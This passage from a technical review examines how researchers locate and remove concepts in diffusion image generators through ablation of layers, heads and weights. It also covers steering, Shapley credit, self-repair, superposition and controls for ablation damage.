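| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The groups contain two or three layers in the smaller models and three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers in XL. Five people compared 132 pairs of images from before and after the replacement, and confirmed the intended change in 93% of cases. In DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 text encoder, the location depended on the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president.

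The first study tested for sufficiency and the second for necessity. Their seemingly conflicting results about cross-attention can both be true if Van Gogh's style needs two adjacent layers together.

OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from another generator, had the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues infer that location depends more on a model's architecture than on its training data. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning left the original locations in place. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net, but its locations for objects and facts differ from those in 1.5.

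Two layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain 16 of its 128 cross-attention heads, and this test can't show which of the 16 matter. Basu and colleagues tested neurons instead of heads, in both the key and value vectors. They ranked the neurons in the chosen layers by how much their activity differed between prompts with and without an artist's style. Switching off 50 to 100 of 1,280 neurons weakened the style, but the images got worse as more were switched off, perhaps because the same neurons also contribute to other concepts.

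### Withholding a concept from blocks of a diffusion transformer

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, applied a similar test to PixArt, SANA and FLUX, but ranked the blocks first. For prompt token $j$ and image token $i$, a block's score is

$$C_{ij}=\left\|\sum_{h}A^{h}_{ij}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{O}_{h}\right\|,$$

where $h$ runs over the block's heads. This is the size of what the block adds to the image token from that word. They average it over image tokens, prompts and seeds. Because the score includes the value vectors and the output matrix, a head that attends to "Batman" but copies nothing from it doesn't count. But the sum hides the heads. One strong head and 24 weak ones can give the same score, and two heads that add opposite vectors cancel out.

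To withhold Batman from the top-ranked blocks, Zarei and colleagues give those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert". In PixArt and SANA, they only need to swap the input to cross-attention. FLUX updates the text vectors from block to block, so they run both prompts and replace the text vectors entering the chosen blocks with those from the neutral run. The image patches retain any information they received from the original prompt in earlier blocks.

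The dataset covers artistic styles, celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. The table shows how many artists' styles PixArt could still imitate as the artist's name was withheld from more of its 28 blocks.

| Blocks without the artist's name | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles still recognisable | 156 | 109 | 32 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

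Four blocks were enough for about 80% of the artists. Zarei and colleagues report that Picasso's style needs 6 to 8 blocks and Van Gogh's about 12, and suggest that simple, abstract styles need fewer blocks than detailed ones. Their evidence for this is thin. They grouped the artists by number of blocks and asked GPT-4o whether the groups matched known features of the styles.

The most important blocks form a narrow group in SANA but are more scattered in PixArt. In FLUX, withholding a copyrighted character from just 2 of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered CLIP similarity. Scores in FLUX also fell much further for characters, landmarks and celebrities than for animals, and Zarei and colleagues conclude that information about animals is more diffuse.

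The difference could also come from the scoring, in which a vision-language model judged whether the named thing was in the picture. Any giraffe counts as a giraffe, but Lionel Messi has to have his own face, so a small loss of information could make him unrecognisable and still leave the giraffe recognisable. Comparing Messi with one particular, well-known giraffe would be fairer.

Zarei and colleagues also checked their ranking against a search through all 28 groups of six adjacent blocks in PixArt, including groups that wrap round from the last block to the first. The best group lowered a score for style by 0.081, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.070. The ranking finds most of the effect with a small fraction of the computation, though it doesn't pick the six most influential blocks. The average over all 28 groups would have served as a control by showing the effect of six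 arbitrary blocks, but the paper reports only the best group's result.

### Details that the prompt leaves open

Images generated from the prompt "a photo of a person" usually suggest a gender. The prompt doesn't mention gender, so masking a word can't reveal where this detail comes from. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated images from such prompts and labelled them with a separate classifier. For each attention layer and denoising step, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the layer's average activity.

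In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes on self-attention layers, which pass information between image patches, were generally more accurate than probes on cross-attention layers. Accuracy peaked near the middle of the U-Net. For gender, Zaleska and colleagues selected the self-attention layer in the middle block and three in the first upsampling block that has attention. Their selections for age and race also included the middle-block layer.

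An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about gender, but not that the layer determines the gender of the people in the images. They therefore steered the model by adding a vector to a layer's activity along the direction that the probe found. They started at step 15 because the probes were unreliable before then. The table shows how far the mix of people in the images is from even, where 0 is perfectly even.

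| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For gender, 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 to about 56 to 44. Steering worked better after self-attention for all three attributes, but with fine-tuning, self-attention did better only for gender. The best place to change a detail therefore depends partly on the method used.

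Zaleska and colleagues compared selected layers with random ones in Stable Diffusion XL by steering 100 pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 best of the 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but did much more damage to the rest of the picture. Selecting layers clearly helps, but since random layers work half the time, layers in much of the network must be able to change the president's identity. In FLUX, steering ten selected layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98% when steering towards women, and the share of men from 39% to 95% when steering towards men.

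The conference abstract of *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* calls the selected layers "causally responsible for making the decisions". The full paper says that these layers separate the options best, which is closer to the evidence. Steering shows that intervening at these layers is enough to change the outcome. To show that the layers normally determine the outcome, one would have to remove the information about gender there and check whether the usual bias disappears.

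Zaleska and colleagues also argue that image generators use different mechanisms for details the prompt leaves open and details it specifies. Their probes distinguished the activity when a man appeared by default from the activity under the prompt "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy, against 50% by chance. But any change of wording alters the activity somewhat. When they trained the steering probes on explicit prompts, gender was also about as balanced as with open prompts (0.087 against 0.089), which suggests that the two cases share much of the same mechanism.

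These results show a gap in the head rankings for Stable Diffusion, which cover only cross-attention. If the prompt asks for "a bowl" and the model draws a ceramic one, the heads that determine the material may be self-attention heads, which the rankings omit. The four layers selected for gender contain 32 self-attention heads, few enough to ablate one at a time.

### Estimating the effect of every weight

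Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, work with the smallest possible unit, the individual weight. Nobody can zero hundreds of millions of weights one by one and generate images each time, so they estimate the effects from a gradient. If $J$ measures how strongly the model produces a concept, removing weight $w_i$ lowers $J$ by approximately

$$J(w)-J(w\text{ with }w_i=0)\approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

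One forward and one backward pass give this score for every weight. Weights with positive scores promote the concept, and those with negative scores suppress it. For removing "parachute", $J$ is the squared difference between the model's noise predictions for "parachute" and for an empty prompt.

They then zeroed the highest-scoring weights, about 0.1% of the total, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image classifier checked 500 pictures for each of ten kinds of object. The table averages over the ten kinds and gives specificity in percentage points.

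| Where they removed weights | Target object recognised | Other objects recognised | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2% | 78.2% | |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% | 69.4 |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% | 52.7 |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% | 16.9 |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% | 1.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a small number of weights holds the knowledge of each concept. Their main results, which are for feed-forward layers, fit this conclusion well. However, removing cross-attention weights badly degraded other objects and still left a quarter of the targets recognisable. A researcher who ablates only attention heads may therefore miss the parts of the network that most specifically affect images of a parachute.

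Part of the gap may come from the method, because single weights in an attention head have no fixed meaning. A head's matching scores depend on its query and key matrices only through the product $W_QW_K^{T}$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_QM)\,(W_KM^{-T})^{T}=W_QW_K^{T},$$

so one could rewrite every weight in both matrices without changing what the head computes. The rewriting would change the score of each weight, but not the sum of the scores over a whole matrix. A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, which rules out most rewritings of this kind, so its individual weights are more meaningful units.

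As with the memorised pictures, removing the weights a model normally uses to draw a concept doesn't remove every way of producing it. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the weights for nudity, two kinds of attack that search for adversarial prompts still produced nudity in 68% and 69% of attempts. For churches, the figures were 48% and 40%.

### Weights that suppress a concept

To find suppressing weights, Nguyen and colleagues defined $J$ differently, as how well the model removes noise from five real photographs of an object when given its name. Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores made the object appear more often. Recognition rose from 7.2% to 27.6% for cassette players and from 69.0% to 98.2% for chain saws, while other objects lost at most about four points. The number of exposed body parts across 4,702 prompts rose from 798 to 991, whereas removing promoting weights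 had cut it to 43.

The effect on nudity was much smaller in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the count rose from 761 to 786. The object scores may also overstate how well the method works, because the same classifier chose the five photographs and judged the results. Some of the removed weights may have suppressed the kind of chain saw that this classifier recognises easily, rather than chain saws in general.

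A test in the opposite direction supports the idea of suppression. Doubling the negative weights cut recognition of the target to 3.5% and left other objects at 70.6%, almost the same result as removing the promoting weights. Multiplying the negative weights by 1.5 had no effect, although it should have had half the effect of doubling if effects grew in proportion to the change in the weights, as the estimate assumes. Recognition may stay high until an object is badly distorted, but the sudden change is also a reason not to trust the estimate for large interventions.

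Removing a head can strengthen a concept, because some of the head's weights may suppress it. The head's total effect is roughly the balance between the weights that promote the concept and those that suppress it. If the promoting weights raise the score for copper by 0.30 and the suppressing weights lower it by 0.28, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.02, so the head looks irrelevant. If the two figures are swapped, removing the head raises the score by 0.02. An experimenter who looks only for drops will miss both cases, so the sign of the effect should be reported as well as its size.

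Suppression also complicates the reversal experiments in Stable Diffusion, because multiplying a head's attention by −2 turns a suppressing head into a promoting one. If some of the heads at the bottom of the Material ranking suppress copper, reversing them added copper, which could help explain why the copper lasted until 71 heads had been reversed. Jeong and Lee's results may include suppressing heads too, since flattening a single head sometimes brought back a missing coaster, although chance could also explain this. Nguyen and colleagues chose weights by sign and didn't remove whole heads, so their results make suppressing heads plausible but don't establish that any exist.

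### Choosing a unit

A test on whole layers finds an effect more readily because it removes every head in the layer, including any that could compensate for the loss of another. It also needs few runs, since the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 form only 15 adjacent pairs, whereas its heads form thousands of pairs. But the result looks the same whether one head produces the effect or all eight contribute, and removing a layer's whole output is more likely to damage unrelated parts of the picture. Because there are so few layers, there are also few comparable sets to use as random controls.

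There are too many individual weights to ablate each one separately, so researchers rely on estimates of their effects. Nguyen and colleagues checked their estimates by zeroing 1,000 small random sets of weights, and the predicted changes tracked the real ones well. But random sets contain few of the extreme weights that the method goes on to remove, so the check is weakest for the weights where accuracy matters most. Selecting individual weights can also split up a single mechanism. If one head copies the look of copper into the bowl, its contribution involves tens of thousands of weights. A list of the top 0.1% might include some of these alongside weights from twenty other places, without showing which ones work together.

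Heads are a reasonable compromise between layers and individual weights, since each head adds a definite term to its layer's output however one rewrites its weights. Testing layers first can greatly reduce the number of head tests. If replacing the prompt in two adjacent layers removes Van Gogh's style, an experimenter can ablate every pair of the 16 heads in those layers, since there are only 120 pairs. Testing only adjacent layers would miss a circuit whose parts are further apart, like the position and shape heads in the small transformer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an experimenter could test for such circuits by also replacing the prompt in each of the 105 pairs of layers that aren't adjacent.

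## Why distributed representation misleads single-head tests

An ablation measures what the picture loses when a head is removed. Even when only two heads are involved, that loss can be zero for a head that supplies copper and large for a head that has nothing to do with copper.

### Two heads and one copper bowl

Suppose at most two heads affect whether a bowl looks like copper, and the intact model's bowl scores 1 for copper. The table shows the drop in the score for four possible arrangements. The interaction is the effect of removing both heads minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

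| Arrangement | Remove head 1 | Remove head 2 | Remove both | Interaction | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| Copper needs both heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Each head supplies half the copper | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Neither head matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one head at a time gives an effect of 0 for each head when either one alone is enough to produce copper, and also when neither matters. Removing both heads together distinguishes these cases. When copper needs both heads, removing either one eliminates it, so each test gives an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, twice the maximum possible loss, and an experimenter could easily and wrongly conclude that each head carries the whole concept.

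The small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained roughly fits the case where both heads are needed, because its shape head relies on the tag from its position head to put the square in the right place.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that two heads are redundant. Suppose each head supplies half the copper, and the scorer marks copper as present if at least 40% of it remains. Removing either head leaves 50%, so the score changes only when both are removed. The measured effects of the three ablations are 0, 0 and 1, the same as if each head could supply all the copper on its own. A graded score makes this mistake less likely.

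### Sharing out the credit

The last column of the table comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's result among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the copper score when the heads in set $S$ are intact and all the others are ablated. With $n$ heads in a set $N$, the Shapley value of head $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

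This is the same as switching the heads on one by one, noting how much the score rises when head $i$ comes on, and averaging that rise over all possible orders. Suppose there are two heads. If either is enough, the first to come on raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. If copper needs both, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score from 0 to 1. Each head comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½ in both cases.

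Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score with all heads on and the score with all heads off, so no credit disappears or counts twice. Scores from single ablations may not add up to this difference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that neither attention weights nor leave-one-out scores, which use the same logic as single ablations, can be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

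But the Shapley value is also ½ in three of the four arrangements. It measures how much each head contributes without showing how the heads combine, so it doesn't replace the pair test.

Testing heads in groups and computing exact Shapley values both take a lot of computation. The 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 form 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples. At 150 images per set, testing them all would take about 1.2 million images for the pairs and 51 million for the triples. An exact Shapley value requires a score for each of the $2^{128}$ (about $3.4\times10^{38}$) possible sets of heads.

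In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated each component's value by sampling random orders of removal. They skipped the parts of each order where too little of the network was left for it to work, and spent most of their samples on components whose place in the top group was uncertain. They applied this to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (the basic units of a convolutional network). Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters left it unchanged.

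That study measured overall accuracy, so general-purpose filters deserved credit. Crediting general-purpose heads would be a problem when testing for a concept such as copper. If copper needs both a head that supplies it and a head that keeps the picture coherent, the two-head table applies, and the coherence head gets half the credit for copper. An experimenter can avoid this by leaving every head outside a shortlist intact. A shortlist of 16 heads has 65,536 subsets, few enough to sample well, including only 120 pairs and 560 triples.

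### When other components make up for the loss

When one redundant head is ablated, the others function as they did before. In compensation, or self-repair, the rest of the network changes its behaviour after the ablation and restores part of the lost function.

The first evidence came from language models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed a large percentage of a trained model's heads, and reduced some layers to a single head, with little loss of performance. Most heads may have done nothing useful, they may have duplicated one another, or the remaining heads may have compensated for those removed.

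Separating these explanations requires two measurements. A head's direct effect is what its output contributes to the result while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the drop after the head is ablated, when later components can change in response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the score of the right word. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. If the score fell by 0.8, later components would be working worse. The paper calls this downstream breakage and doesn't count it as self-repair.

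In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate for ablated attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the leading answer's score. Part of this came from later attention layers, which contributed more. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less. These ablations removed whole layers, so the 70% may not hold for single heads.

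Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such changes aren't a reaction to damage. Suppose a later component always cancels 60% of the signal it receives. Removing a head that adds 0.5 also removes 0.3 of cancellation, so the score falls by 0.2. The numbers are the same as in the self-repair example, but no backup has switched on.

Weakening the head gradually should distinguish a cancelling component from a backup. A cancelling component's contribution should change linearly, whereas a backup's should stay flat until the signal falls below a threshold and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of one or two key neurons in each of four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the key neurons. Lines fitted to three strengths predicted the results at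 two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

This is good evidence for cancellation on one task. But Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not apply to the rest of the network. On either account, ablating a single head understates its contribution.

To check for compensation in an image generator, one could work within a single denoising step:

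1. Run the intact model up to that step, and save the outputs of all later layers.
2. Ablate the head, let the later layers respond, and record the predicted noise.
3. Ablate it again, but overwrite the later layers' outputs with the saved ones.

If the prediction moves much further towards the one for "a clay bowl" when the later layers can't respond, those layers were compensating. Ablating the suspected backup together with the head takes less work, but the result would look the same if the two heads were simply redundant.

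### Can later denoising steps repair the picture?

An image generator may also compensate for an early ablation, because it still has the prompt and many more steps in which to redraw what is missing.

The closest direct evidence comes from removing tokens rather than heads. Binglei Li and colleagues removed the first token of Infinity-2B, which represents the whole image. Accuracy on GenEval fell from 64.6% to 11.4% when they removed it from the first scale onwards, but only to 62.9% when they removed it from the fourth scale onwards. They interpret this as the model failing to compensate for the loss early on but succeeding later. A simpler explanation is that the token has already passed on its information by the fourth scale, so there is little to compensate for. Removing the token at the first three scales and then restoring it would be a better test.

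In FLUX.1 they removed three heavily attended tokens during different parts of denoising:

| Tokens removed during | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steps | 67.1% |
| First half | 65.5% |
| Second half | 65.0% |
| All steps | 64.8% |

If the second half of the steps repaired damage from the first, removal in the first half alone should do clearly less damage than removal throughout. It caused a drop of 1.7 points instead of 2.3, a difference too small to show much. Wu and Summa also limited their masking in Stable Diffusion 3 to the early, middle or late steps, and found no loss of quality in any of them. Masking throughout did no harm either, so there was no damage for later steps to repair.

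Jeong and Lee's head ablations are more informative. When they ablated heads only in the early steps, from step 50 down to step 40, the contrast between memorisation and dominance stayed much the same as with ablation throughout. If the remaining 40 or so steps, with every head intact, had usually brought back the memorised pictures, the contrast should have shrunk. This is evidence against the later steps repairing whatever the early steps settle, which is probably mostly layout. A material such as copper may take shape later, and the model may be better at restoring it. One could test this by ablating the top heads for Material during only the first ten steps and comparing the copper score with the score from ablating them throughout.

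### One head, several concepts

Stable Diffusion 1.4 can draw thousands of nameable things with 128 cross-attention heads, so it can't give each thing its own head. A network can fit more concepts into a vector than the vector has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little instead of being at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. A single head can therefore serve many concepts. The heads that responded to all three of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso are a likely example.

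Suppose a head adds 0.7 units of copper and 0.4 units of stripes, along two directions $u_c$ and $u_s$ of length 1 whose cosine similarity is 0.5:

$$o=0.7\,u_c+0.4\,u_s .$$

If a head contributes to both copper and stripes, zeroing it removes both, and an experimenter who scores only copper will wrongly conclude that the head is specific to copper. Scoring stripes as well would expose the mistake. A specificity score therefore needs to include a wide range of other concepts, including some that resemble the target.

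The experimenter could also remove only the copper direction from the head's output, by subtracting $(o\cdot u_c)\,u_c$. This removes all the copper but leaves 0.3 units along the stripe direction instead of 0.4, because the two directions overlap. Even a precise intervention therefore does some damage to neighbouring concepts, and the damage grows with the overlap.

Superposition also affects comparisons between heads. If copper is 0.7 of one head's output and a tiny part of another's, zeroing the second may still damage the picture more. The size of the overall change is therefore weak evidence about how the heads represent copper, and so is a failure to find a head that affects copper alone.

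### Damage from inputs the model never saw

Later layers were trained on the outputs of intact heads, so an ablation can degrade the image for reasons unrelated to the concept. The clearest case in an image generator is Qwen-Image-2512, which produced a mosaic when Li and colleagues ablated a small fraction of its rendering heads.

Milder changes to a network often disrupt its output less than deletion does. *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared deleting each block of a network with compressing its weights. The generated images differed from the originals by an average of 1.18 after deletion and 0.23 after compression, measured as a distance scaled by the number of parameters removed. Deleting early blocks could make generation fail completely. Complete deletion is clearly a harsh test, though part of the gap may reflect how much useful information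 each method removes.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, devised a control for this kind of damage. If an ablation replaces an output $x$ with its average $\bar x$, it changes the network's activity by $\Delta=\bar x-x$. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. This change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it has no connection with what the component was computing. The part of the damage that depends on content is

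$$C=\text{damage}(\Delta)-\text{damage}(\text{shuffled }\Delta).$$

One study tested whole blocks of image classifiers. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control, a shuffled change, lowered it by nearly the same amount. Without the control, a ranking of these blocks would have looked like a ranking of their contributions. In the classifier DeiT-Small, real and shuffled changes differed significantly in seven of twelve layers, so the control can detect when the content of a change matters.

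Shuffling can also be too disruptive, because it puts large numbers where the network normally has small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Flipping the signs of random entries keeps each number's size in place, so it is a useful second control. For an image generator, the experimenter could apply either control to the term that a head adds to its layer's output.

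Pair tests need the same control, because two disturbances can do more harm together than separately, regardless of what they contain. For the four pairs of MambaVision blocks that interacted most, removing both blocks did 1.44 to 2.26 times as much harm as the sum of the single effects. Shuffling both blocks' changes in the same way, which preserves any tendency to push in the same direction, did 1.33 to 1.69 times as much harm as the sum. Removal did significantly more harm than the control for only one pair. Much of what looked like one block compensating for another was therefore a general effect of disturbing the network twice.

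The difference between real removal and the shuffled version was much greater for large groups of blocks. The effect of removing all six attention blocks was nearly seven times the sum of their individual effects, compared with 2.5 times for the shuffled version. Blocks that seem dispensable when removed one at a time can therefore matter a lot as a group.

In Z-Image, general damage to the images explains the effects of removing heads better than redundancy among heads for particular objects does. Binglei Li and colleagues removed the heads that concentrate most on one token. Removing 50 lowered four scores by 2.4% on average, and removing 100 lowered them by 5.8%, more than twice as much. This acceleration comes almost entirely from one measure of human preference. GenEval accuracy fell by 3.2 points with 50 heads removed and by 4.7 with 100, so the loss of objects didn't accelerate.

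### Finding a concept and editing it

Researchers often locate a concept in order to edit it, but the best place to edit may be somewhere else. Hase and colleagues (2023) raised this objection for language models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hase's group found that editing layers that causal tracing had not picked out could also change a stored fact. Tracing shows where information passes in the intact network, whereas an edit can override that information anywhere along its path or add new information further on.

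Nguyen and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the objection applies to image generators too. Zeroing weights worked best in the feed-forward layers and damaged other objects badly in cross-attention. Yet Unified Concept Editing, a method that rewrites cross-attention weights, did well in their tests:

| Method | Chain saws recognised | Other objects | Churches recognised | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
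| No edit | 69.0% | 79.2% | 76.2% | 78.4% |
| Zeroing the located weights | 0.0% | 69.2% | 1.6% | 73.5% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.0% | 75.7% | 15.2% | 80.2% |

The rewriting method did less damage to other objects in both cases, though it removed churches less completely. An experimenter who had ruled out cross-attention because of the zeroing test would have missed a good place to edit. The methods differ in what they do to the weights as well as where they do it, so the comparison isn't a clean test of location. Zaleska and colleagues came closer to a clean test when they found that self-attention was the better place to steer age and race, but not the better place to fine-tune them.

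A direct test would apply one editing method to each layer in turn and check whether the layers with the largest ablation effects also give the best edits. If the correlation were weak, ablation could still explain how the model normally draws a parachute, but it would be a poor guide to which layer to edit to remove parachutes.

### What small groups of heads are good for

Head-level work can still be useful despite these problems. An engineer who wants less nudity in a model's pictures needs a small set of heads whose ablation reliably reduces it with little damage to everything else. It doesn't matter whether other heads could also produce nudity, as long as they don't do so for the prompts people write.

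Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, make a good case for this in language models. They ranked the heads of Mistral-7B by how much of each head's output they could reconstruct from words related to a topic. Reversing the sign of 8 heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably worsened the model's answers about countries and affected its other answers less. Reversing 32 heads chosen for offensive words cut toxic responses to 49% of their original number on one benchmark and 66% on another. With random heads from the same layers, the figures were 95% and 113%.

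The ranked heads clearly matter more than their neighbours, but half or more of the toxic responses survived, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads alone hold the concept. Wu and Summa make the related point that a component of an image generator can help control a picture without being necessary for it. Redundancy can cause this. If either of two heads can make an object look copper, strengthening one may turn a clay bowl to copper even though removing it has no effect.

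The evidence that a group of heads represents a concept is strongest when ablating the group removes the concept on new prompts, leaves other concepts intact, and has a larger effect than ablating random heads from the same layers. If ablating 10 selected heads has as much effect as ablating 100 random ones, the concept is concentrated, even if it is also distributed across several heads.

### Directions and sparse features

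Researchers can also study units smaller than a whole head. *Head Pursuit* splits each head's output into a few directions, taken from the matrix that a language model uses to turn its final activity into words. One head's main directions were "December", "July" and other months, and another's were numbers. An image generator ends in a noise prediction, so it has no such list of directions with words attached. Bae and colleagues instead took directions from each head's own weight matrices.

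A sparse autoencoder learns them from data. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activity vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_k$,

$$x\approx b+\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and training pushes most of the amounts $f_k(x)$ to zero. There can be far more directions than $x$ has dimensions, so copper and stripes can each get their own even if they overlap. A direction can also collect contributions from many heads. To ablate copper, the experimenter sets its amount to zero and leaves the rest of $x$ alone.

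This handles superposition better than zeroing a head does, but the sum never matches $x$ exactly, and the part it leaves out may contain part of the copper representation. Training can also split one concept over several features, or produce a feature that is easy to label but that the generator doesn't use. Each feature therefore needs the same tests as a head.

The features that *DifFRACT* (2026) found for "left" and "right" in FLUX.1-schnell passed such a test. But changing both features moved the red object far more reliably than weakening the "left" feature alone, so using a better unit of analysis doesn't remove the need to intervene on several units at once.
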